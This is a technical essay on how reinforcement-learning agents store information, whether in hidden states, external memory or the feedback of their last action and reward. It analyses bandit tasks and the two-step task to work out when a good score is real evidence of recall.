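Peshkin and colleagues describe two ways to add such a memory. Writing to it can be a separate action, which adds only a few actions but takes up a time step. Alternatively, every action can specify both a movement and the memory's new contents, which takes no extra time but multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$ for a memory of $L$ bits. They chose the first option and compared two learning algorithms, SARSA and a simplified version of VAPS. On a track with five locations, most runs of both algorithms found the shortest solution,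 although some later lost it.

A later version of the task added a second loading place, where picking up a load brought a punishment. VAPS still came close to the best possible policy, but SARSA did not. When an agent picked up the wrong load while exploring, SARSA lowered its estimates for all the choices that led there, including the good ones, while VAPS mainly penalized the unlikely choice that had caused the problem.

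The cart doesn't need a separate memory if it receives its last action. The bit is 1 when the cart is driving right and 0 when it is driving left, so the cart could continue in the same direction until it reached an end. Its actions would then also store the information it needs, which is the direction it should be moving.

In Bakker's maze, by contrast, a separate memory bit is useful. The agent can set it according to the cue, walk east without changing it and read it at the junction. Bakker tested this design with a learner that kept a table of values and could switch one memory bit on and off. It performed worse than the LSTM and an older recurrent network, the Elman network. The task requires only one bit, so the problem was learning to use it. Bakker suggests the learner had trouble because, unlike the two networks, it didn't calculate how past events had affected its performance.

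Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, investigated why such memories are hard to learn. Their agents chose two actions at every step, one for the environment and one for the memory. In the first test, an agent had to reach a cookie, but a force it couldn't observe usually pulled it down when it tried to move up. Pressing a button turned the force off. One bit of memory could record whether the agent had pressed the button, but neither of two standard algorithms learned to use that bit consistently.

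They argue that binary memory gives the agent too much freedom. The agent can record, before it has touched the button, that the force is off. Since that record normally occurs when the cookie is within easy reach, the learning algorithm assigns it a high value, which encourages the agent to write it too early. In their design, the agent also has to rewrite binary memory at every step, so the memory is open to the same copying errors as the action loop.

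Their alternative was a short list of past observations. At each step, the agent chooses only whether to add the current observation, and if it does, the oldest entry drops out. The list can lose an important observation, but it contains only observations that occurred. A second version also stores the action the agent took at the time.

They compared these lists with an LSTM in several environments, using the same learning algorithm and 30 runs for each combination. In two hallway navigation tasks, the LSTM did no better than acting at random, while agents with lists of six entries solved both. In two grid worlds designed to test memory, agents with lists of three entries found good solutions in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor solutions. Training with the observation lists was 1.06 to 9.85 times faster on ordinary processors. The agents with lists had no hidden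 state, so recurrence isn't always the more effective way to learn a memory task.

One of their examples applies directly to the action loop. An agent always receives the same observation and must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward. Its memory can hold one action, and the best policy saves every action it takes, so the memory always contains the last one. The agent performs action 1 when the memory is empty, action 2 after action 1, and action 3 after action 2.

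*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the situation that follows, kept switching between this policy and one that earned nothing. Under the best policy, the agent is one step from the reward after it performs action 2. The memory doesn't show whether action 1 came before, so the algorithm assigns the same value whether it did or not. Performing action 2 first therefore looks like a faster way to the reward, although it makes the reward impossible to reach.

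Toro Icarte and colleagues found that estimating values from longer stretches of experience and giving the agent a larger memory both reduce such problems. A one-step trace allows the first but not the second. They also proved that an agent with enough memory for the best policy isn't guaranteed to learn it.

Some agents still use external memories. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes agents that look up relevant entries in a store before each action and update the store afterwards, and it treats the store as an approximation of a belief state. Such a store can hold far more than a single action can, and the agent does not have to repeat entries to keep them.

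### Traces that cover many steps

Some agents receive an input that summarizes many past steps. Tao, White and Machado (2022), in *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs*, tested *exponentially decaying traces*, which follow the rule

$$M_t = \lambda M_{t-1} + g(o_t, a_t).$$

Here $g$ converts the current observation and action into a list of numbers, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. An event from $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\lambda^k$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and about 0.005 after 50.

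Tao and colleagues describe summaries of an agent's history by their *depth* (how far back they reach) and *resolution* (how well they preserve individual steps). A decaying trace has high depth but low resolution because it adds many steps together. A one-step trace keeps the last action and reward exactly but nothing earlier, so its resolution is high and its depth is only one step.

In the action loop, old information survives only if the policy keeps choosing actions that preserve it, whereas a decaying trace follows a fixed formula and so retains some information about an event whatever the agent does next. In Bakker's maze, a decaying trace of observations would still depend slightly on which cue the agent had seen when it reached the junction, even though the agent moved east at every step. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the difference would shrink to about a third of its original size after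 10 steps and to less than a thousandth after 70.

Tao and colleagues tested decaying traces in a task where a boat collects lobsters from pots at two of three locations. The pots refill at random times, and the boat must be at a pot to check it. An agent without recurrence that received only the current observation moved back and forth between the empty location and one of the pots. With a decaying trace of what it had observed at each pot, the agent could estimate how long ago it had emptied each one. It learned to visit both and earned more. Tao and colleagues also found that adding such traces to a recurrent network could improve performance further.

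An agent that receives a decaying trace can respond to events from many steps ago even when neither its hidden state nor its last action carries information about them. Removing the last action and reward from its inputs would leave the trace in place.

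## The view that a trace the agent writes and reads counts as memory

A programmer can compute a decaying trace in separate code and feed it to a network as an input, or build the same formula into the network as a fixed recurrent layer. The agent makes the same choices either way, but only the second network has a hidden state. If this difference is only one of description, the difference between a hidden state and the loop that feeds the agent's last action back as an input may be too. The agent in the hop-and-stride corridor would then remember the cue, and the last-action input would be part of its memory.

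### Moving the hidden state out of the network

Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States*, show that every recurrent network has an equivalent with no recurrence. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state that the network carries into step $t$. One function gives the action and another gives the next hidden state:

$$a_t = \phi(o_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \psi(o_t, h_t)$$

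Now store $h_t$ outside the network, and let the network receive it as an input along with the observation. The network outputs its usual action and also a "write" $w_t$, which the environment adds to the stored numbers:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + w_t, \qquad w_t = \psi(o_t, h_t) - h_t$$

After the step, the store holds $\psi(o_t, h_t)$, exactly as before. The computation is the same, but the policy now has no hidden state.

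The change of description did affect training. Zhang and colleagues used a method designed for policies without recurrence. Simpler controllers work out useful memory contents, and the network learns to imitate them. In one task, the first time step showed which of two holes a peg belonged in, but the simulated robot arm couldn't move until the second. The network with external memory inserted the peg correctly for both holes, while an LSTM moved to a point between them. External storage can also complicate training. *Memory-R2*, a 2026 paper on language-model agents, points out that written memory makes an agent's past actions part of its future environment. Two attempts that have stored different things no longer face the same situation, so an algorithm that ranks them against each other compares them unfairly.

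Zhang and colleagues got the idea partly from networks that had no memory but could often complete tasks that seemed to need it. Such a network could leave the robot's joints at slightly different angles and speeds depending on what had happened, then respond to those differences.

The agent's boundary is therefore open to choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that some of its key quantities change depending on which one is chosen. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person acts and senses with, or as part of the surroundings.

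### Otto's notebook

Abel et al. and Martin et al. both draw on *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a paper in the philosophy of mind. Clark and Chalmers propose that when part of the world does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the *parity principle*.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and makes the same walk. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

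Clark and Chalmers argue that describing Otto instead as reacting to an input, because he saw an address and went there, adds a step to every explanation of his behavior and gains nothing. Their argument also fits the hop-and-stride corridor. The agent reacts to its last action at each step, but to explain why it hops on some runs and strides on others, one has to go back to the cue.

Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he consults it constantly, can easily access its contents and trusts what he finds. They are less sure whether he must also have accepted the information when he wrote it down. The last-action input is at least as accessible as a notebook, since it arrives at every step, and a trained policy can act on it without checking it. However, Otto's entries last without rewriting, while the action loop needs a new copy at every step. This makes the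 loop closer to using one's fingers during a calculation, a case Clark and Chalmers also accept.

*Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) describes a brainless organism that leaves a trail as it moves and uses this external record to avoid places it has already explored. When the molds had to get around a U-shaped barrier to reach food, 96% succeeded within 120 hours if they could use their trails, compared with 33% if they couldn't. *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (Sims and Kiverstein, 2021) argues that this is a case of extended cognition, and that such trails may have evolved before internal spatial memory.

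### What an artifact guarantees

Martin and colleagues try to state the idea mathematically. Their artifacts, such as the folded page, are observations that guarantee an earlier one. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if, for some earlier time $t'$,

$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

The earlier observation doesn't have to be useful. In Bakker's maze, the junction is an artifact of the plain corridor, because the agent must pass through the corridor to reach the junction, but it is not an artifact of the north cue, because it also follows the south cue.

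Their *Artifact Reduction Theorem* concerns a history $H$, which lists an agent's observations and actions. If $H$ contains an artifact and the earlier observation that it guarantees, one can delete the earlier observation and still predict the next one equally well. To see why, let $O_{t-k}$ be the deleted observation and $H'$ the history without it. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It splits into two parts:

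$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term is what the deleted observation adds to the rest of the history. The artifact is still in $H'$ and determines what the deleted observation was, so the term is zero. For example, someone who sees a page's folded corner doesn't need a separate record of having seen the page before it was folded.

The theorem shows that a record is redundant, but this doesn't guarantee that a learning agent will need less memory. To test whether it does, Martin and colleagues compare an environment with an *artifactless copy*, which has enough added randomness that no observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred. They measure an agent's capacity by its number of learnable weights. An agent *externalizes memory* if no agent of the same design with equal or smaller capacity performs as well in the copy. In a talk in May 2026,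 Martin and colleagues added a second condition: the agent must perform at least as well as some larger agent does in the copy. The difference in capacity between the two agents is then an upper limit on how much memory the first has externalized.

### Paths on a grid

In the experiments, an agent searched a grid of 13 by 13 cells for a goal. It received 1 point for reaching the goal and then returned to the start. Each cell had its own faint pattern of noise, and the largest agents could see the nine cells around their position. There were two types of agent, neither of which had a hidden state. One used *linear Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. The other was a *DQN*, which estimates the values with a neural network.

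Martin and colleagues ran each size of agent 30 times with no visible path and 30 times in each of several settings where something was visible. The table shows the linear agents' average total reward by number of weights per action.

| Visible on the grid | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
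| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, a 16-weight agent earned more than three times as much as a 64-weight agent without a path. In every other setting, the 16-weight agent earned less than the 64-weight agent without a path. With DQN, Martin and colleagues found externalization for the shortest and slightly longer paths, the random path and the landmarks, but not for the path that veered away. DQN failed to learn a good policy with the fading trail, so they tested that setting only with linear agents.

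The large effect with the shortest path is weak evidence about memory of the agent's own past, because the researchers drew that path and it could guide the agent without recording anything the agent had done. They also made the linear agents smaller by cropping their view. A 16-weight agent saw only 16 pixels, while a 576-weight agent saw the full image, so the comparison varies how much an agent can see as well as how much it can store. The weights hold what the agent has learned over many episodes, such as a route to the goal, not what has happened in the current one.

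Martin and colleagues check their results against Sims and Kiverstein's three conditions for external memory. A record must help the agent act, it must be open to change, and something must select what is relevant. The agent can't change the fixed paths, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the conditions may need refining. One could also conclude that a fixed path isn't the agent's memory.

The fading trail is the best test, because the agent creates it by moving. With this trail, the 256-weight agent significantly outperformed a 400-weight agent without one. But the 400-weight agent was easier to beat because, without a trail, it had done worse than the 256-weight agent. With the trail, the 256-weight agent scored 757 points more than an agent of the same size without it, a gain of about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is too small to rule out chance. In the talk,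 Martin and colleagues describe the trail as meeting their definition only approximately.

### The last action as an artifact

Martin and colleagues define artifacts only for observations. They consider an extension to actions straightforward, but note that testing it would require artifacts that, unlike their paths, record earlier actions. The last-action input records an earlier action. The following analysis applies their definitions to this input and is an inference, not a result from their paper.

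If the observation includes the last action, an agent that copies its actions perfectly through the hop-and-stride corridor satisfies the definition. The observation "corridor, hop" can occur only after a north cue, so it is an artifact of that cue. By the theorem's reasoning, one could then delete the cue from the history without losing information about what comes next.

With a 1% error rate per copy, the input no longer qualifies, because it no longer guarantees anything about the cue. After ten copies it still carries more than half a bit about the cue and is well worth using. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that some external memories may provide only partial information, and the action loop of any agent that explores at random is one of them.

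The last action also differs from a trail on the ground. A trail records that the agent passed through a cell, whatever its policy. A hop indicates a north cue only if the policy hops after north cues and strides after south cues. Early in training, the last action may indicate nothing about the cue, so whether it is an artifact depends on the policy as well as the environment.

An experiment based on the capacity definition could train recurrent agents with hidden states of different sizes, with and without the last-action input, and find the smallest size that reaches a given score in each case. In the hop-and-stride corridor, an agent with the input needs no hidden state, while one without it needs a hidden state that can hold at least one bit.

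However, removing the input also hides which action the agent has just sampled, so a bandit player's score could fall even if it had never used its actions to store anything. In the corridor, a better control would keep the input but give "hop" and "stride" the same code, "forward". The input would still show that the agent had moved but could no longer carry the cue. Even this control would show only how much hidden state the task requires, because an agent with more hidden state than it needs might keep the cue there even when its actions could carry it.

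### An objection from mechanism and failure

The claim that a network has learned to remember is usually about its internal mechanism. Suppose two agents both turn correctly at the end of the hop-and-stride corridor, one because its hidden state holds the cue and the other because its actions do. If someone changes the last-action input from "hop" to "stride" just before the junction, the second agent turns the wrong way and the first does not. In a corridor with only one way to move forward, the second agent can only guess. Saying that both agents remember the cue doesn't help predict which one will fail.

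Philosophers have raised related objections to the extended mind. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, supporters of embedded cognition reject the claim that parts of the environment can literally be parts of the mind. *Is external memory memory?* (Michaelian, 2012) argues that human memory and notebooks have different functions, and concludes that external memory is not memory. Human memory alters and recombines what it stores, and people evaluate what they retrieve before accepting it, whereas a notebook is designed to preserve information unchanged. Martin and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper for its conditions on external memory.

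That argument doesn't transfer easily to recurrent networks. A hidden state that keeps four counts for a bandit resembles a notebook at least as much as it resembles human memory. The difference in how the agents fail is a stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on what human memory is like.

In a similar case from Clark and Chalmers, Twin Otto is identical to Otto except that his notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. They take this as evidence that the notebook plays an active part in producing behavior. They also point out that brains are unreliable too, such as when people are asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes that those people have no memories. Rowlands adds that critics misread the parity principle when they take it to require external processes to resemble internal ones. On this view, a wrong turn after someone changes the input is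 what one should expect from damage to a memory, and erasing the first agent's hidden state would have a similar effect.

This reply gives a good reason to say that the whole system remembers. It doesn't show that the network has learned to keep the cue in its hidden state, and the second agent's network hasn't. To predict how that agent will behave in a new corridor, a researcher needs to know which component holds the cue.

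### Claims that depend on the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) provides a way to separate the two kinds of claim. Suppose a learner has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The situations are equally likely, but an earlier processing step makes them look the same, so the learner predicts 0.5 for both. If that step is part of the environment, there is only one situation and the prediction is right. If it is part of the agent, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each. A standard formula for the learner's guaranteed reward gives 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, although the learner, its data and its actual reward are the same.

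The same division applies to the action loop. In the hop-and-stride corridor, the agent's policy is memoryless if the last action is part of its observation, but not if the agent includes the loop. How much memory the agent has also depends on whether the loop counts as part of it. This may partly explain why reinforcement-learning researchers use "memory" for many different things and have no common method for testing it, as *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) finds.

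Whether a researcher classes the last-action input as observation or memory doesn't affect how often the agent turns correctly or how many bits the input carries about the cue. It also doesn't affect what happens when the researcher changes that input or erases the hidden state, provided the researcher specifies which numbers to change and when. For example, if changing "hop" to "stride" makes the agent turn the wrong way, it does so whether the researcher calls the change a false observation or a damaged memory.

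## Which tasks can be solved from the last action and reward alone

Before changing an agent's inputs, a researcher can use a task's rules to work out how well a trace-only policy could do. An agent's score is evidence of recall only if it is higher than any trace-only policy could achieve. The trace-only scores below for Wang and colleagues' tasks were calculated from the published rules and are not results from their paper.

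### A bandit with an informative arm

One of Wang and colleagues' bandits tests whether an agent will give up reward now to gain information for later. It has 11 arms, and the agent gets five pulls per episode. One of the first ten arms is the target, which gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The target changes at random between episodes. Arm 11 always gives a tenth of the target's number, so it gives 0.3 if arm 3 is the target. The trained agent learned the best strategy, which is to pull arm 11 once and then pull the target four times.

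A trace-only policy can follow the same strategy with three rules, so the agent does not have to remember which arm is the target.

| Last action | Last reward | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | arm 11 |
| arm 11 | one tenth of *j* | arm *j* |
| arm *j* | 5 | arm *j* |

From the third pull on, the agent only has to repeat its last action. The lookup in the second row is also easy to learn, because Wang and colleagues gave the agent a separate input for each possible value of the last reward.

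The first pull pays 0.55 on average and the other four pay 5 each, for an expected total of 20.55. No policy can earn more on average, even one with a complete memory. An agent that starts with one of the first ten arms has a one in ten chance of hitting the target and earning 25. If it misses, it does best to pull arm 11 next, for an average total of 16.55. The expected total from starting this way is about 17.4.

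Thompson sampling never pulls arm 11, because that arm is never the best one. It tries the other arms one at a time until it finds the target, and earns 11.0 on average. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether training would teach the agent to give up immediate reward for information. The trained agent's advantage over Thompson sampling shows that it did, but doesn't show recall.

A researcher could test for recall by replacing the agent's third pull with a pull of an arm that isn't the target. The last action is then that arm and the last reward is 1, whichever of the other nine arms is the target. An agent with a record of the target can go straight back to it, but a policy that uses only the last action and reward has to guess or pull arm 11 again.

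### Two arms with opposite payout rates

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on two-armed bandits in which the payout rates add up to 1, so every pull provides evidence about both arms. A reward from arm A suggests that A is the better arm, and so does the lack of a reward from arm B. In the easiest version, one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, so the outcome of any pull points to the better arm 90% of the time.

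*Learning to Learn in Two Armed Bandit Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of task and reports that even simple recurrent networks learn to exploit the link between the arms. Win-stay lose-shift also exploits it by always choosing the arm that the latest outcome favors, so it is right 90% of the time from the second pull on.

The Bayes-optimal policy counts how many outcomes have favored each arm and pulls the one that is ahead. After one outcome, it makes the same choice as win-stay lose-shift. After two, the outcomes either agree or cancel out, and if they cancel out the agent has to guess. It is then right with probability

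$$0.9^2 + \tfrac12\,(2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1) = 0.90.$$

A third outcome breaks the tie and raises this to

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

Perfect memory therefore doesn't help until the fourth pull. In an episode of five pulls, win-stay lose-shift would choose the better arm 4.10 times on average, and the optimal policy 4.24 times. An experimenter would need many episodes to tell the two policies apart.

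Wang and colleagues used episodes of 100 pulls, which separate the two policies clearly. The table shows each policy's expected *regret*, the reward it loses by not always pulling the better arm.

| Payout rates | Random choice | Win-stay lose-shift | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 40 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 25 | 12.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 10 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

In the hardest version, even an optimal player makes many mistakes, and win-stay lose-shift does only slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues report that agents trained on linked arms performed about as well as the Gittins index, so they almost certainly did much better than win-stay lose-shift.

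But a trace-only policy could do better than win-stay lose-shift here, because the agents also had the time step as an input. A policy with this clock could follow win-stay lose-shift on pull 2, then keep following it except that it ignores losses on arm A when choosing an odd-numbered pull and losses on arm B when choosing an even-numbered one. In the easiest version, it would be right 90% of the time on pull 3, as before, but 93.6% of the time on pull 4. It would then level off at about 94%, which cuts the regret over 100 pulls from 8.3 to about 5.3.

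The improvement comes from feeding the agent's last action back as an input. If the agent pulls arm B on pull 3, both earlier outcomes must have favored B, so its last action carries evidence from before the last outcome. Better-designed schedules might improve on this. A fair comparison therefore needs the best trace-only policy with the same inputs as the agent, including any clock, and training may be the easiest way to find it.

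### Independent arms

If the arms are independent, a loss on one arm is no evidence that another is better, and win-stay lose-shift has less to go on. The rule is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analyzed it for a player who earns a dollar for every head and can toss either of two coins. The coins land heads with unknown probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the long run, the player earns

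$$\frac{\alpha+\beta-2\alpha\beta}{2-\alpha-\beta}$$

dollars per toss. Compared with always tossing the better coin, this loses at most about 17 cents per toss. The worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other does 59% of the time. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose 50 cents. Robbins also described a rule that compares the average results of the two coins so far, while tossing each of them now and then on a fixed schedule. Its long-run loss is zero, but the player has to keep a running record.

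The result extends to any number of arms. Suppose that after each loss the agent moves to one of the other arms at random. It then visits all the arms equally often in the long run, because its choice of where to go next doesn't depend on their payout rates. A visit to arm $i$, which pays with probability $p_i$, lasts $1/(1-p_i)$ pulls on average and ends with exactly one loss. One visit to each of $k$ arms therefore contains $k$ losses, and the long-run reward per pull is

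$$1-\frac{k}{\sum_i \frac{1}{1-p_i}}.$$

With two arms, this reduces to Robbins's formula.

For example, take five arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Visits to them last 1.11, 1.43, 2, 3.33 and 10 pulls on average, or 17.87 in total. Each visit ends with a loss, so five of those pulls are losses and the agent averages a reward of 0.72 per pull. Random choice averages 0.5, and always pulling the best arm averages 0.9. The agent spends 56% of its pulls on the best arm without storing anything about it, because losses there are rare.

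This formula allows win-stay lose-shift to be added to Duan and colleagues' comparison. If payout rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging the formula over random sets of arms gives 0.74 per pull for 10 arms and 0.82 for 50. Because the agent starts on a random arm, its average over a limited number of pulls can't exceed these figures. Win-stay lose-shift would therefore earn at most about 74 points in their 10-arm, 100-pull task and 411 in their 50-arm, 500-pull task, while RL² earned 83.5 and 438.9. Leaving an arm less readily after a loss wouldn't raise the strategy's long-run average, because it would lengthen the visits to every arm in the same proportion.

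RL² therefore probably used a longer record. In the shorter task, the evidence for this is its lead of about 10 points over win-stay lose-shift, not its lead of 34 points over random choice.

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) adds to Mikulik and colleagues' evidence that older outcomes are useful in bandits. Its agent was a transformer, a network that receives a window of recent history instead of carrying a hidden state forward. The agent's total reward on a three-armed bandit fell sharply when the window was smaller.

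A small change in what the actions mean can make the last action and reward more useful. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (2023) describes a bandit where the agent chooses to stay with the current arm or switch to another. Win-stay, lose-shift then needs only the last reward, because the environment keeps track of the current arm.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish two ways of making decisions. A *model-free* learner becomes more likely to repeat an action if a reward followed it. A *model-based* learner knows where its actions usually lead and chooses the one most likely to reach its goal.

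In Wang and colleagues' version, an episode has ten trials. Each trial starts in state S₁ with a choice between two actions. Action a₁ leads to state S₂ 75% of the time and to S₃ otherwise, and a₂ does the reverse. One of these states gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state changes at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities never change.

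The standard analysis measures the agent's *stay probability*, which is how often it repeats its first-stage choice, after grouping trials by whether the agent received a reward and whether the transition was common or rare. Suppose the agent chose a₁, reached S₃ by a rare transition and received a reward. A model-free learner tends to choose a₁ again because that choice led to the reward, whereas a model-based learner switches to a₂ because a₂ is more likely to lead to S₃. Wang and colleagues' agent showed a clear model-based pattern, although they had trained its weights with a model-free algorithm.

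A trace-only policy might produce this pattern by using its second-stage action to record which state it reached. When the agent makes its next first-stage choice, it observes S₁ again and can no longer see the second-stage state, and the last reward shows only whether that state gave a reward. However, an episode of ten trials lasts 20 steps, so the agent apparently also acts in the second-stage state. Wang and colleagues describe the reward as depending only on the state, so the agent could use a different action in each state without affecting its reward.

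The policy chooses a₁ in S₂ and a₂ in S₃, and it follows win-stay lose-shift in S₁. The table shows what happens after a trial that began with a₁.

| Transition | Second-stage action | Reward | Next first-stage choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, to S₂ | a₁ | yes | a₁ (stay) |
| Common, to S₂ | a₁ | no | a₂ (switch) |
| Rare, to S₃ | a₂ | yes | a₂ (switch) |
| Rare, to S₃ | a₂ | no | a₁ (stay) |

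This policy has no hidden state and does no planning, yet it produces the full model-based pattern. It also earns nearly as much as an optimal player. The better first-stage action brings a reward 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and the other action 30% of the time. After the first trial, the policy chooses the better action 90% of the time, so it earns 0.66 per trial and 6.44 over the episode. A player that kept count of all outcomes would earn 6.69, and random choice would earn 5.00.

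This policy depends on the second-stage action. If the agent took no action in S₂ or S₃, its last action at the next choice would be its previous first-stage choice, and the trace wouldn't show which state the reward came from. A trace-only policy could still repeat choices that led to a reward, but it would show the model-free pattern and earn 5.72. In that version of the task, a model-based pattern would be good evidence of recall.

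In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step task, the trace-only policy acts without any of the three things that *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists as necessary for performing the task: a way to learn gradually from feedback, a way to evaluate actions using the transition structure, and a memory that lasts from the first decision to the outcome. Training has already built the useful facts about transitions into the policy's fixed rules. The policy doesn't need to remember its first decision, and it carries forward only the second-stage state, which it records in an action. The list may still be right about people. In support of it, the paper cites a finding that people rely less on model-based strategies when another task overloads their working memory.

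### Other strategies that look model-based

Before researchers tested deep meta-learning agents on the task, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that several strategies without planning can look model-based. They simulated a simplified task in which 80% of transitions were common. The two second-stage states gave rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

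Akam and colleagues simulated an agent called "reward-as-cue". If the last trial was rewarded, it chooses the action that usually leads to the state where that trial ended. Otherwise, it chooses the other action. The trace-only policy for Wang and colleagues' task is the same strategy, with the second-stage action in place of the state. Akam and colleagues found that reward-as-cue received more rewards than model-free learners, the better-known of which was rewarded on 59.4% of trials. A calculation from the task's rules gives about 60.4% for reward-as-cue. The model-based agent reached 64.9%.

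Another of their agents, called "latent-state", estimates which second-stage state currently gives more reward and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule after every trial. It then picks the action associated with the state that is more likely to be the better one. It doesn't plan either, but unlike reward-as-cue it needs a memory of many trials. Since both agents produce a model-based pattern of stay probabilities, the pattern doesn't show that an agent plans or that it remembers many trials.

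Even an ordinary model-free learner that ignored transitions showed part of the pattern in the simplified task. When such a learner strongly prefers the better action, it usually chooses it, so common transitions are more often rewarded and rare ones more often go unrewarded. These outcomes are therefore most frequent when the learner already has a strong preference, and it tends to repeat its choice because of that preference. The effect disappeared when Akam and colleagues adjusted the analysis for whether each choice had been the better one.

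The amount of reward doesn't distinguish model-free from model-based agents in the original version of the task either. In that version, people also choose between two options at the second stage, and the reward probabilities drift between 0.25 and 0.75. Akam and colleagues' model-free and model-based agents both received a reward on about 56% of trials. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning doesn't improve performance on this version.

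The influence of older trials distinguishes reward-as-cue from the strategies with longer memories. Akam and colleagues measured how well the events of each earlier trial predicted the current choice. Only the last trial had any effect for reward-as-cue, while the effect faded gradually over several trials for the latent-state and model-based agents. Like a same-trace test, this analysis tests for effects of the past that the most recent events can't explain.

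Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, made this kind of comparison with trained recurrent networks. They fitted model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state models to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state models fitted best, but only the latent-state model was consistent with the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. The networks moved closer to the latent-state model with more training.

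Their analysis of the networks' activity supports the same conclusion. The activity fell into groups according to the last second-stage state and reward. Within each group, it varied along a curve, and the position on the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. Every point in a group followed the same state and reward, so the differences probably came from earlier trials. A network using the reward-as-cue strategy would not be expected to show these differences, so they are much better evidence of recall than a model-based pattern of stay probabilities.

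It also fits what Wang and colleagues suspected about their own agent. They thought it might be a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task, citing Akam and colleagues. But both reward-as-cue and latent-state would fit that description, and only latent-state needs a long memory.

### When success requires recall

Most of these tasks become much better tests of recall if something overwrites the trace before the agent has to choose. Suppose that in the informative-arm bandit, the agent has to press a separate "wait" button after every pull, and pressing it gives no reward. Its last action and last reward are then the same before every later choice, whichever arm is the target. A trace-only policy can do no better than to keep pulling arms from the first ten, at 1.4 points per pull, for a total of 7.0. An agent that remembers the target can still score 20.55. With this added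 step, almost any good score is evidence of recall, which the original task couldn't provide.

The added step works only if the agent can't use it to store information. If pressing any of the 11 arm buttons also counted as waiting, the agent could press the target's button during the wait and then press it again for the next pull. A trace-only policy would then reach 20.55 again.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained meta-learning agents on a version of the two-step task that requires fixation steps between the outcome and the next choice. The agent loses 0.1 points for any other action during these steps. If it fixates as required, its last action and reward contain no information about the previous trial when it makes its next choice.

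A penalty of this size doesn't always rule out storage, though. Suppose Wang and colleagues' task had the same penalty and no other consequence for failing to fixate. The agent could fixate when it intended to choose a₁ next and accept the penalty when it intended to choose a₂. It would lose an average of 0.05 points per fixation step. Knowing the last outcome adds 0.16 points per trial, so the agent would gain overall only if there were three or fewer fixation steps.

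Another approach is to make the last trial less informative. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transition probabilities, so that the action that usually led to one state now usually leads to the other. Ji-An and colleagues analyzed data from 17 mice that performed this version of the task. A fixed rule that links rewards in a state to a particular action no longer works, because the right action changes with each reversal. With the probabilities from Akam and colleagues' simplified task, a policy that uses only the last trial would be rewarded about 56% of the time, down from 61%, excluding the trials just after a reversal. An agent also can't tell from the last trial alone whether its transition was common or rare. To respond to that difference, the agent has to know which state each action has usually led to over a longer period.

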